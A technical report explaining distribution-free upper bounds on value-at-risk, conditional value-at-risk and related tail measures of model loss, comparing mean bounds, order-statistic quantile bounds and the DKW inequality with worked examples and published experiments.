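# Distribution-free bounds on value-at-risk and other tail measures of model loss

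## Loss distributions, risk measures and kinds of guarantee

A tail measure of model loss summarises how badly a predictive model does on its worst cases. To compute one, an analyst runs the model on examples with known answers and gives each output a numerical loss, which is higher for worse outputs. The two best-known tail measures come from finance. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a high quantile of the loss, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss beyond that quantile. A model with a low average loss can still fail badly on a small share of its inputs, and both measures describe those failures.

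A tail measure computed from a finite sample of losses may be too low. To account for this, a distribution-free bound sets an upper limit on the true tail measure. The limit is computed from n held-out cases (the calibration sample), and the true measure exceeds it with only a small, stated probability, whatever the shape of the loss distribution. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gave a general framework for such bounds in machine learning, and the definitions below follow it.

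### Ten losses and what to read off them

Suppose a classifier lists the objects in a photograph, and the loss for one photograph is the share of the objects present that the classifier missed. Ten photographs give these losses, sorted from smallest to largest:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 1.0

The mean loss is 0.2, so the classifier misses a fifth of the objects in a photograph on average. The 0.9-VaR is the smallest value that is at least as large as the loss on 90% of the photographs. Nine of the ten photographs have a loss of 0.4 or less, so the 0.9-VaR is 0.4. The 0.9-CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10% of photographs. Here that is a single photograph in which the classifier misses every object, so the 0.9-CVaR is 1.0.

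The general definitions need a little notation. Write Z for an input, Y for the correct answer, h for the model and ℓ for the scoring rule. The loss on a random case is then X = ℓ(h(Z), Y). Its cumulative distribution function, the loss CDF, is F(x) = P(X ≤ x), the share of cases whose loss is at most x. In the example F(0.2) = 0.8 and F(0.4) = 0.9. The quantile function runs the other way, from shares to losses:

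F⁻¹(p) = inf{x : F(x) ≥ p}

In words, F⁻¹(p) is the smallest loss that at least a share p of cases do not exceed. A quantile-based risk measure is a weighted average of these quantiles,

R(F) = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp,

where the weight function ψ is never negative and integrates to 1. Some authors call the same family distortion risk measures. The choice of ψ decides which part of the loss distribution counts, as the weights that Snell and colleagues list make plain:

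| Risk measure | Weight ψ(p) | Value on the ten losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 for every p | 0.2 |
| β-VaR | all the weight on the single point p = β | 0.4 (β = 0.9) |
| β-CVaR | 1/(1−β) for p ≥ β, otherwise 0 | 1.0 (β = 0.9) |
| VaR-interval | 1/(β_max − β_min) for p between β_min and β_max, otherwise 0 | 0.3 (from 0.7 to 0.9) |

The VaR-interval averages the quantiles between two levels. Snell and colleagues recommend it for users who want to exclude some extreme cases as outliers but cannot say exactly where the outliers begin.

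Many texts describe CVaR as the mean of all losses at or above VaR. On the ten photographs, that definition gives the mean of 0.4 and 1.0, which is 0.7, although the worst tenth has a mean loss of 1.0. The two calculations agree when the loss distribution is continuous but can differ when several cases share a value or the sample is small. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) describes Rockafellar and Uryasev's solution, a weighted average that counts only as much of the borderline loss as falls inside the tail. At β = 0.85, for instance, the worst 15% includes all of the worst photograph and half of the next one, so the CVaR is (0.10 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.4)/0.15 = 0.8. The formula with ψ gives the same answer without a special rule.

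VaR is ambiguous here because every number from 0.4 to 1.0 separates the best nine photographs from the worst one. The convention above picks the lowest. Acerbi and Tasche point out in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR does not depend on that choice. They call the measure expected shortfall, and *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* (2013) lists two more names, average value-at-risk and expected tail loss. According to *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017), some authors treat CVaR and expected shortfall as synonyms, while others reserve "CVaR" for the cruder conditional mean. Here both names mean the weighted average.

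### Three numbers that the user sets

A guarantee on a tail measure involves a quantile level β, a failure probability δ and a target α, and readers new to the subject tend to confuse β with δ. For example, if β = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 0.95 over the draw of the calibration sample, at least 90% of photographs have a loss no higher than 0.5.

β is a proportion of cases, δ is a proportion of calibration samples, and α is a value of the loss. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 shifts attention to rarer failures. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 leaves the tail measure unchanged but gives more protection against a misleading calibration sample. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) suggest 10% as a representative δ and let α depend on the loss, which is sensible because a missed object and a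 missed stroke are not measured on the same scale.

The meaning of α varies between fields. Work on prediction sets (sets of answers meant to contain the correct one) commonly uses α for the share of cases the sets may miss, which corresponds to 1−β here, while finance texts often use α for the quantile level itself.

### What "distribution-free" assumes

Distribution-free bounds still require assumptions. The calibration losses must be independent draws from the same distribution as the losses in use, and the calibration cases must not have been used in training. Some results need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition under which reordering the cases does not change their joint probability. A finite bound on the mean or CVaR also requires a known maximum possible loss, because no finite sample can rule out a rare and enormous one. The share of missed objects meets this condition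 because it cannot exceed 1.

A distribution-free bound assumes nothing about the shape of F, which may be smooth, lumpy or badly skewed. This is useful for the ten losses, which a normal curve fits badly. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put about a quarter of all losses below zero, although losses cannot be negative, and would give a 0.9-CVaR of about 0.71 instead of the sample's 1.0.

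The model can also be any black box. Bates and colleagues note that even its training data may come from a different distribution, since their proof only requires the calibration data and future data to have the same distribution. The bound is still valid for a poor model, though it will be high.

However, the guarantee covers the distribution as a whole and does not identify which inputs fall into the bad tenth. Users might prefer a guarantee for each input, but *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) cites a known result that, in regression problems, no procedure can guarantee coverage at every input with finite prediction sets unless it makes further assumptions.

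### Population, batch and average guarantees

Even with the risk measure, β, δ and α all fixed, "the risk is below α" can mean three things.

A **population guarantee** bounds R(F), the risk over the whole distribution of cases. R(F) exceeds the ceiling computed from a calibration sample for at most a share δ of such samples. Snell and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for all quantile-based risk measures, and Bates and colleagues do so for the expected loss. A population guarantee suits a model that will handle a very large number of cases.

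A **batch guarantee** is about the next m cases, such as the 500 scans that a clinic will process next month. The VaR of those cases varies from month to month even if F never changes, so δ has to cover the chance that the batch is unrepresentative as well as the chance that the calibration sample is. With m = 1, the mean, VaR and CVaR of the batch all equal the one loss, and β has no effect. As m grows, the batch comes to resemble the population, and a batch guarantee differs less from a guarantee about the population.

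An **average guarantee** bounds the expected loss and has no δ. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) choose a setting λ of the model, such as the score above which the classifier lists an object, so that the expected loss on the next case is at most α. The expectation is over both the calibration data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024), so some calibration samples may lead to a λ whose true risk is above α, provided that the risk from others is low enough to keep the average within α. In a tumour-segmentation experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set α = 0.1 for the average share of tumour pixels missed, calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on the remaining 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the risk had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average guarantee held, but if the spread was roughly symmetric,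 the risk was above 0.1 in about 45% of the splits.

The size of the difference is easiest to judge when all three have exact formulas. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives these formulas for a cutoff placed at one of the sorted calibration scores, assuming exchangeable data without ties. In the example used here, the scores are losses, n = 99, and the cutoff is the 90th smallest loss. The quantity of interest is the share of future losses at or below that cutoff.

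- Averaged over calibration samples, exactly 90/100, or 90%.
- For the population, the share depends on the calibration sample and follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and it falls short of 90% for about 46% of samples.
- For a batch of 100 future cases, the count follows a Beta-Binomial distribution with the same two parameters, and the standard deviation of the share rises to about 4.2 points.

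This cutoff covers 90% of losses on average over calibration samples, but for nearly half of those samples it falls below the population's 0.9-VaR, so an analyst who reports it as "a bound on the 0.9-VaR" would be wrong that often. To cut that chance to 5%, the analyst would have to use the 95th smallest loss instead. Larger samples bring the share of population losses at or below the cutoff closer to 90%. Marques calculates that this share is within 5 percentage points of 90% with probability 95% once n reaches 128, but that getting within 1 point takes 3,448 calibration cases.

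A population guarantee implies an average one at a lower level. If at least 90% of the population lies under the cutoff for at least 95% of calibration samples, then the average share under the cutoff is at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Hulsman gives this argument in general form. He also shows that a prediction set calibrated to hold on average satisfies some population guarantee, though not necessarily with the β and δ the user wanted.

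Papers do not always distinguish guarantees about the population from guarantees about a finite test batch. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) opens with a goal for the population, an inequality on R(F) that should hold with probability 1−δ. However, the proof of its upper bound and its theorem about the chosen λ concern the risk on a finite test batch, which had 500 cases in the experiments. The paper treats the population only as the limit when the batch size m tends to infinity. The method can still be useful, but a reader who takes the opening formula at face value will wrongly think the theorem bounds the population risk.

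The same paper also gives a guarantee that holds on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues had shown how to keep the β-quantile of the next loss below α without any δ, by requiring that the next loss exceed α with probability at most 1−β. They left open whether the same could be done for CVaR. Shi and colleagues say they resolve this problem, but they bound the expected value of the batch's risk, which is a related but different quantity. In a batch of one, the CVaR is the loss itself, so the bound reduces to a bound on the mean, whatever β the user chose. It approaches a bound on the tail only as the batch grows.

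### Where the ideas come from

The oldest work comes from statistics, where Wilks in 1941, Scheffé and Tukey in 1945 and Tukey in 1947 studied tolerance regions. These regions contain a desired fraction of a population with high probability, for example 90% of future cases with probability 99%, and are built from sorted observations without assuming a shape for the population's distribution. The risk measures came from finance. Longerstaey and Spencer described VaR in the RiskMetrics technical document of 1996, Rockafellar and Uryasev published their work on optimising CVaR in 2000, and Dowd and Blake treated both as members of the quantile-based family in 2006. In machine learning, Vovk and his collaborators began to develop conformal prediction in the late 1990s to give any model prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk,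 2012) connected this method to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, whose coverage follows the Beta distribution seen above. Bates and colleagues then extended the high-probability guarantee from coverage to the expected value of other losses. In 2022, Snell and colleagues combined these lines of work by bounding the whole loss CDF from sorted calibration losses and using that one bound to derive an upper bound on the mean, VaR, CVaR or any other measure with a weight function ψ. To their knowledge, no earlier work on distribution-free guarantees had targeted CVaR or the VaR-interval.

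## Why a bound on the average loss says little about the worst cases

A low bound on the mean loss does not protect against bad cases, as two hypothetical classifiers show. Both miss 6% of the objects in a photograph on average. The steady classifier's losses are spread evenly between 0 and 0.12. The erratic one finds every object in 94% of photographs and misses every object in the other 6%.

The steady classifier's 0.95-VaR is 0.114. The erratic classifier has a loss of 0 on only 94% of photographs, which is less than 95%, so its 0.95-VaR is 1.0, the worst possible value.

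Both classifiers have a mean loss of 0.06, so any upper bound on the mean that holds for one also holds for the other. More calibration data would not help, because even the exact mean would not distinguish them. The mean can also rank the two in the wrong order. If the erratic classifier failed on 5.5% of photographs instead of 6%, it would have the lower mean, but its 0.95-VaR would still be 1.0.

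### How a bound on the mean works

The classic bound is Hoeffding's, from 1963. It applies to n independent losses between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and sample mean X̄. The danger is that a lucky sample puts X̄ below μ by ε or more.

The derivation starts from Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has average m, the probability that it reaches a level c is at most m/c. Applying this to exp(t·Σ(μ − Xᵢ)), for any t > 0, and using independence to split the expectation into n equal factors gives

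P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) · (E[e^(t(μ−X))])ⁿ.

The next task is to limit the expectation on the right without knowing the distribution. Its logarithm has value 0 and slope 0 at t = 0. The second derivative at any t is the variance of μ − X under a reweighted distribution, and the reweighted variable still lies in an interval of length 1. No variable confined to such an interval can have a variance above 1/4, so the logarithm is at most t²/8. The whole right-hand side is then at most exp(nt²/8 − tnε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, and the result is

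P(μ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the upper confidence bound: with probability at least 1−δ,

μ ≤ X̄ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055, so a sample mean of 0.06 gives a bound of 0.115. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) shows that for losses between a and b, the margin is proportional to b − a.

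Hoeffding's bound is loose here mostly because of the variance. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) describes the bound as in effect assuming the worst case, a loss that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which has a variance of 1/4, whereas the steady classifier's variance is 0.0012.

Bates and colleagues compare two improvements, one of which is the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound. It uses the smaller of two limits on the probability of a sample mean as low as the one observed. The first limit is a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the fact that a loss with a low mean cannot have a variance near 1/4. The second, due to Bentkus, is e (about 2.72) times the matching binomial probability. The bound is nearly tight for losses that are always 0 or 1, although an exact binomial calculation is better for those. It can be very loose for other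 losses because it ignores how much they actually vary.

The Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound adapts to how much the losses vary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, explain it as a game. For each candidate mean R, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that losses will be below R. If the true mean is R or higher, the gambler's expected wealth never grows, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. We can therefore rule out any candidate for which the wealth does exceed 1/δ (20 units for δ = 0.05), and the upper bound is the lowest candidate ruled out. The gambler bets more when the losses so far have varied little, so steady losses rule out high candidates sooner.

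The table applies the formulas from Bates and colleagues to the two classifiers, assuming 500 calibration cases, a sample mean of exactly 0.06 and δ = 0.05. The last bound depends slightly on the order of the losses.

| | Steady classifier | Erratic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding bound on the mean | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus bound on the mean | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Waudby-Smith-Ramdas bound on the mean | about 0.067 | about 0.09 |
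| True 0.95-VaR | 0.114 | 1.0 |

The last of the three bounds differs between the classifiers, but this difference reflects uncertainty about the mean. It disappears as n grows and both bounds approach 0.06, whereas the difference in VaR does not change.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, give a betting interval for the mean. Its width approaches that of the usual normal approximation in large samples. In their own simulations, a randomised version was generally the narrowest interval, narrower even than Gaffke's, which has now been proved valid according to *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026). These advances bring the bound closer to the true mean, but even the exact mean would not be enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

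### What a mean bound does imply about a quantile

A mean bound does carry some information about the tail, because a low mean leaves little room for large losses. Suppose losses are never negative and let q be the β-VaR. By the definition of a quantile, at least a share 1−β of cases have a loss of q or more. Those cases alone contribute at least q(1−β) to the mean, and no other case can subtract from it. So μ ≥ q(1−β), or

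VaR ≤ μ/(1−β).

This is Markov's inequality again, now applied to the loss itself. Replacing μ with an upper confidence bound U gives a bound on VaR that holds for every β at once whenever μ ≤ U, and hence with probability at least 1−δ.

Dividing by 1−β makes the bound loose at high quantile levels. If U = 0.05 and β = 0.9, the bound on VaR is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. So if a classifier misses at most 5% of objects on average, a user can conclude only that it misses no more than half the objects in at least nine photographs out of ten. The bound rises to 1 at β = 0.95 and to 5 at β = 0.99, and neither is informative because the loss cannot exceed 1. In general, a mean bound of U gives no information about VaR at quantile levels of 1−U and above. To use a mean bound to show that the 0.99-VaR is below 0.5, an analyst would have to show that the mean is below 0.005.

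The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound on VaR. For example, a classifier that misses 49% of the objects in 10.2% of photographs and none in the rest has a mean loss just under 0.05 and a 0.9-VaR of 0.49, almost exactly the limit. The same formula also bounds CVaR, because the worst 1−β share of cases cannot contribute more than the whole mean. CVaR equals the limit whenever all the loss falls within that share.

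Knowing the variance as well as the mean would help distinguish the two classifiers. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, shows that VaR is at most μ + σ√(β/(1−β)), where σ is the standard deviation. At β = 0.95, this bound is 0.21 for the steady classifier and more than 1 for the erratic one. However, the analyst would need an upper bound on σ from the same sample, and even with σ known exactly, the bound for the steady classifier is nearly twice its true VaR.

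Snell and colleagues call conversions of this kind weak. In one of their tests on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, a Hoeffding-Bentkus bound of 0.097 on the mean loss gave a bound of 0.968 on the 0.9-VaR, while the VaR on test data was about 0.15.

### Choosing a threshold by the mean or by the tail

The choice of measure matters even more when the analyst uses it to choose the model's settings. Snell and colleagues tested this on three tasks: listing the objects in MS-COCO photographs (80 categories), labelling the emotions in Go Emotions Reddit comments (28 categories) and classifying CIFAR-100 images (100 categories, one per image). In each task, a trained model scores every category and predicts those whose scores reach a threshold.

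The loss is one minus the average of the share of correct categories that the set includes and the share of wrong categories that it leaves out. The loss therefore rises when the threshold is so high that the set misses correct categories, or so low that it includes wrong ones.

Each of 1,000 trials drew 500 calibration cases at random and considered 500 evenly spaced thresholds, with δ = 0.05. For every threshold, a single method, the Berk-Jones bound on the whole loss CDF, supplied guarantees for the mean, VaR, VaR-interval and CVaR. Snell and colleagues then picked the threshold with the lowest guarantee for one target measure and recorded what that threshold guaranteed for all of them. Because the bounding method never changed, the differences come from the choice of target. These are the average guarantees, leaving out the VaR-interval:

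| Dataset | Threshold chosen by | Mean | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go Emotions | Mean | 0.147 | 0.503 | 0.700 |
| | VaR | 0.178 | 0.230 | 0.627 |
| | CVaR | 0.241 | 0.314 | 0.570 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean | 0.156 | 0.507 | 0.664 |
| | VaR | 0.202 | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| | CVaR | 0.353 | 0.466 | 0.627 |
| MS-COCO | Mean | 0.088 | 0.203 | 0.472 |
| | VaR | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.460 |
| | CVaR | 0.107 | 0.190 | 0.453 |

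On MS-COCO, VaR and CVaR both use β = 0.9. For the other two datasets, Snell and colleagues state a VaR-interval of 0.6 to 0.9 but no separate β for VaR. That β must have been below 0.9, because some of the guaranteed VaRs are lower than the guaranteed average over the interval, and a 0.9-VaR could not be lower than that average.

Choosing the threshold by VaR instead of the mean has the largest effect on Go Emotions, where the guaranteed VaR falls by more than half, from 0.503 to 0.230, while the guaranteed mean rises from 0.147 to 0.178. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed VaR falls by about a fifth and the guaranteed mean rises by nearly 30%. On MS-COCO, the guaranteed VaR falls only from 0.203 to 0.179.

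The loss function probably explains why the first two datasets have a VaR of almost exactly 0.5 when the mean sets the threshold. If an example has one correct category and the set misses it, the first share is 0 and the second is close to 1, so the loss is slightly more than 0.5. The mean can stay low despite a fair number of such misses if the loss on the other examples is small. But once the misses exceed a fraction 1−β of examples, the VaR jumps to about 0.5. A lower threshold brings the misses back below that fraction but makes the sets longer for all examples.

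Those longer sets may not be useful. A CIFAR-100 prediction that contains the right category and 81 of the 99 wrong ones has a loss of about 0.41, the same as the guaranteed VaR when VaR sets the threshold. Few users would call that prediction a success, and whether it is better than a short set that misses the right category depends on how well the loss function reflects their needs. Targeting CVaR on CIFAR-100 looks like a poor tradeoff even by the paper's own measures, because the guaranteed mean more than doubles, from 0.156 to 0.353, to lower CVaR from 0.664 to 0.627.

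All these figures are guarantees, and the actual losses on new data were lower. Shi and colleagues criticise the approach for overestimating risk, so the gap between two guarantees may be larger or smaller than the gap in actual performance. When Snell and colleagues compared bounding methods on MS-COCO, they noted that the method with the best guarantee usually also had the lowest actual loss, but the difference could be small or zero.

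### When the mean is the right target

The mean is still the right measure when losses add up and only the total matters. Suppose the steady and erratic classifiers each process 10,000 photographs. The expected total loss is 600 for both. In about 95% of such batches, the steady classifier's total lies between 593 and 607 and the erratic one's between 553 and 647, so their very different tails make little difference to the total. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), on deciding which model outputs to trust, likewise relies on the fact that a limit on the expected loss per case also limits the total over many cases.

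The mean also takes less data to estimate. All 500 calibration cases inform it, whereas only 25 of them lie in the worst 5%. In Snell and colleagues' MS-COCO tests, 500 cases gave a guaranteed upper bound of 0.055 on the mean loss, close to the 0.048 measured on test data. The best guaranteed bound on CVaR was 0.419, about twice the measured 0.207. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for approving AI agents for business use, warns that tail estimates are weak when few cases fall in the tail. It recommends a verdict of "insufficient evidence" when the bound is too imprecise, rather than a looser limit.

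A bound on the mean can still require a large sample when the mean is small. Bates and colleagues suggest that a sample is large enough when the bound is within 10% of the true mean. In their simulations, that took around 1,000 cases for a mean of 0.1 but about 10,000 for a mean of 0.001. A bound on the mean also depends on knowing the largest possible loss, which a bound on VaR does not require.

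The mean is also easier to verify than VaR. If ten hospitals use the same model, each can report its total loss and number of cases, and an auditor can compute the overall mean from those figures. The auditor cannot compute the overall VaR from ten separate VaRs and would need the individual losses, or at least their distribution.

A suitable loss function could make tail measures unnecessary, by giving disastrous failures a very large loss and bounding the mean as before. Bates and colleagues do this in an illustration with brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and the mildest error has a loss of 0.1. This approach is sound if the user can defend those numbers, under which one missed stroke is as bad as 1,000 of the mildest errors. But allowing losses of up to 100 raises Hoeffding's margin for sampling error, with 500 cases, from 0.055 to 5.5. A bound that adapts to the variance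 would usually do better, but it still has to allow for strokes too rare to have appeared in the sample.

The two kinds of case differ in whether small losses elsewhere can make up for a large loss to one person or event. A shop that forecasts demand for thousands of products can recover the money lost on a bad umbrella forecast through slightly better forecasts for everything else. A patient whose tumour the model missed is not helped by its accuracy on other patients' scans. Whoever bears the loss must also survive it for later gains to make up for it. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) includes battery storage operation among its applications of tail-risk control. A storage operator can offset an ordinary bad day against good ones, but not a day that bankrupts the business.

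When many people bear the losses, how those losses are distributed becomes a question of fairness. Snell and colleagues cite a 2019 proposal by Williamson and Menon to use CVaR as a fairness measure, because it equals the highest mean loss in any subgroup of a given size. The appropriate measure can differ even between two parties to the same decision. If a model wrongly rejects one large insurance claim and slightly overpays a hundred small ones, the errors may cancel out for the insurer, so the mean loss is a suitable measure for it. The overpayments don't compensate the rejected claimant, so a guarantee meant to protect claimants has to limit the tail.

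## Bounding one quantile with sorted losses

To bound VaR from above, an analyst sorts the calibration losses and reports one of them. With 500 cases and β = 0.9, the analyst has to pick a loss further up the list than the 450th smallest, X(450). Although 90% of the sample lies at or below X(450), it is below the true VaR for about 54% of calibration samples when losses vary continuously. The analyst can use the binomial distribution to calculate how much further up the list to go.

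### Which loss to report

Suppose F is continuous, and let X be the loss on a random case. Then F(X) is the share of all cases with a loss no higher than X. A random case has a 30% chance of being among the 30% of cases with the lowest losses, and the same holds for any other percentage, so F(X) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Applying F to the calibration losses keeps them in order, so F(X(k)) has the same distribution as U(k), the k-th smallest of n independent uniform draws. This holds for every continuous F, so the analyst does not need to know the shape of the loss distribution.

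X(k) is at least as large as the β-VaR exactly when F(X(k)) ≥ β, so we need the probability that U(k) ≥ β. This happens when at most k−1 of the n uniform draws fall below β. Each draw falls below β with probability β, independently of the others, so the number that do is binomial:

P(X(k) ≥ F⁻¹(β)) = P(Bin(n, β) ≤ k−1).

The upper confidence bound is X(k) for the smallest k that brings this probability to at least 1−δ. The analyst has to choose β and δ before looking at the losses.

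The Beta distribution gives the same answer. For U(k) to land near u, k−1 draws must fall below u, one near u and n−k above it. The density of U(k) is therefore proportional to u^(k−1)(1−u)^(n−k), so U(k) has a Beta(k, n−k+1) distribution. Its mean, k/(n+1), is the average share of future losses at or below the bound.

For n = 500 and β = 0.9, the binomial formula gives these probabilities:

| Loss reported as the bound | Chance that it is below the true 0.9-VaR |
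|---|---|
| X(450) | 54% |
| X(451) | 48% |
| X(461) | 5.5% |
| X(462) | 3.9% |
| X(478) | 0.0003% |

At δ = 0.05, the bound is X(462), because X(461) falls just short of 95% confidence. X(462) has 38 calibration losses above it, compared with an expected 50 above the true VaR. On average, 92.2% of future losses fall at or below X(462).

The failure probability here is 3.9% instead of 5% because k has to be a whole number. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this overshoot a major limitation of the method, particularly in small and moderate samples. With 500 cases, rounding k moves the bound by less than one place in the sorted list.

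This bound is closely related to the bounds on the mean in the previous section. VaR is at most t exactly when no more than a share 1−β of cases have a loss above t. The share of cases with a loss above t is the mean of a yes/no loss, equal to 1 when the original loss exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Hulsman shows that applying Bates and colleagues' method for bounding an expected loss to this yes/no loss, with an exact binomial bound, selects the same order statistic.

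### Ties and discrete losses

Many losses are not continuous. For example, the share of objects missed in a photograph can take only a few values, and a calibration sample may contain hundreds of zeros. The same k still gives a valid bound, because ties can only reduce the chance that the bound is too low.

The proof by Snell and colleagues starts with a uniform draw U and sets X = F⁻¹(U), which has the right distribution for any F, rather than turning losses into uniform draws. Because F⁻¹ is nondecreasing, X(k) = F⁻¹(U(k)). By the definition of F⁻¹, F(F⁻¹(u)) ≥ u for every u, with strict inequality when u falls inside a jump of F. Hence F(X(k)) ≥ U(k), so F(X(k)) is at least β whenever U(k) is, and the binomial formula gives a lower limit on the probability that the bound holds. Hulsman writes that Scheffé and Tukey extended the result to discontinuous distributions in 1945.

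The erratic classifier from the previous section, which has a loss of 0 on 94% of photographs and 1 on the rest, shows how large the effect can be. Its 0.9-VaR is 0. With 500 calibration cases, X(462) is 0 unless more than 38 photographs have a loss of 1, which happens in about 6% of samples. The bound is therefore exactly right in about 94% of samples and far too high in the others. It is never too low, so its actual failure probability is zero rather than the nominal 3.9%.

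### Why the DKW inequality gives a higher bound

A common alternative is the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which dates from 1956 and which Massart sharpened in 1990. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of calibration losses that are at most x. The one-sided inequality limits how far this sample share can exceed the true share F(x) at any x:

P(Fₙ(x) − F(x) > ε for some x) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

provided that the right-hand side is no more than 1/2. The margin is therefore the same as in Hoeffding's bound on the mean: ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.0547 for n = 500 and δ = 0.05. At a loss where the sample share is at least β + ε, the true share is at least β with probability 1−δ. The analyst therefore uses k = ⌈n(β + ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is ⌈477.4⌉ = 478.

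The DKW bound is 28 places beyond the 450th loss, while the exact bound is 12 places beyond it. One cause is that DKW uses the same margin everywhere, although a sample share varies less near the ends of the distribution than in the middle. The standard deviation of a sample share is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true share, so with 500 cases it is 0.022 at the median and 0.013 at the 0.9-quantile. DKW also covers every quantile at once, so its margin must allow for the worst deviation anywhere. In a rough calculation with normal approximations, using the median's margin at the 0.9-quantile accounts for about 7 of the 16 extra places, and covering every quantile accounts for the other 9.

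Those extra places are useful to an analyst who needs a whole curve of quantile bounds, though other methods use them more efficiently in the tail. They are unnecessary for one quantile chosen in advance. X(478) is below the 0.9-VaR in about 3 samples per million, although the analyst would have accepted 50,000.

The effect on the reported loss depends on how steeply losses rise in that part of the list. In the MS-COCO tests by Snell and colleagues, dividing δ among the 500 thresholds left a failure probability of 0.0001 for each. At that level, the exact method uses the 474th smallest loss and DKW uses the 498th. The average guaranteed VaR was 0.166 for the exact method and 0.287 for DKW. The VaR on test data differed much less, at 0.132 and 0.150, so the exact method mainly improved the guarantee.

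### The smallest usable sample

The highest loss an analyst can report from the sample is X(n), the largest. It falls short of the β-VaR only when all n losses do, which for continuous losses has probability βⁿ. The method therefore needs

βⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/β).

For β close to 1, ln(1/β) is approximately 1−β, so at δ = 0.05 the minimum sample size is about 3/(1−β). Each extra nine in the quantile level requires ten times as many cases. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum by only about half.

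The table gives the minimum number of cases at δ = 0.05, the number required to use the second-largest loss instead, and the number required for DKW to give any bound.

| β | Largest loss | Second-largest loss | DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 150 million |

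DKW does so much worse because its margin must be at most 1−β, the share of the distribution above the β-quantile. This requires n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2(1−β)²), which grows with the square of 1/(1−β).

With fewer cases than the minimum in the first column, the only safe bound is the largest possible loss, and if losses have no maximum, the analyst cannot give a finite bound. Suppose an analyst wants to bound the 0.95-VaR from 50 cases, and every loss is 0. A model with a loss of 0 on slightly less than 95% of cases and the maximum loss on the rest would produce 50 zeros nearly 7.7% of the time, and its 0.95-VaR is the maximum. Any rule that gives a figure below the maximum after 50 zeros would therefore be wrong too often for that model.

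We can also fix the sample size and solve the formula for β. For the ten photographs at the start of this report, the largest loss is a valid bound at δ = 0.05 only for quantile levels up to 0.05^(1/10), about 0.74. The largest of ten continuous losses would fall below the 0.9-VaR 35% of the time.

A sample that barely meets the minimum size gives a valid but unstable bound. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) demonstrates this for engineers who use the largest result from 59 simulation runs as an upper limit on the 0.95-quantile. It draws 1,000 samples of 59 values from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, and records how widely the largest values vary. The paper treats this variation as a weakness of the method but accepts that the statistics are correct.

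The Beta distribution implies that the largest of 59 losses lies between the 0.9505-quantile and the 0.9991-quantile in 90% of samples. For a lognormal loss with a median of 1 and a log-scale standard deviation of 1, that range is 5.2 to 23, while the true 0.95-VaR is 5.2. Using the second-largest of 93 losses instead narrows the range to between 5.2 and about 14. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) calls these two methods the first-order and second-order versions of the rule.

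Between two steps in k, adding cases makes the bound less likely to fail, but the analyst can't yet use a lower-ranked loss. With 92 cases, the analyst must still report the largest loss, and the bound has only a 0.9% chance of failing. With 93, the analyst can report the second-largest loss, which brings the chance of failure back up to almost exactly 5%.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

The rule "59 runs for 95% of cases with 95% confidence" comes from Samuel Wilks. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), he developed the theory of tolerance limits in 1941 to meet a need raised by Walter Shewhart, the founder of statistical quality control. Wilks's limits are a suitable pair of sorted measurements and are valid for any continuous distribution, whereas the usual limits on a manufacturer's output assume normally distributed measurements.

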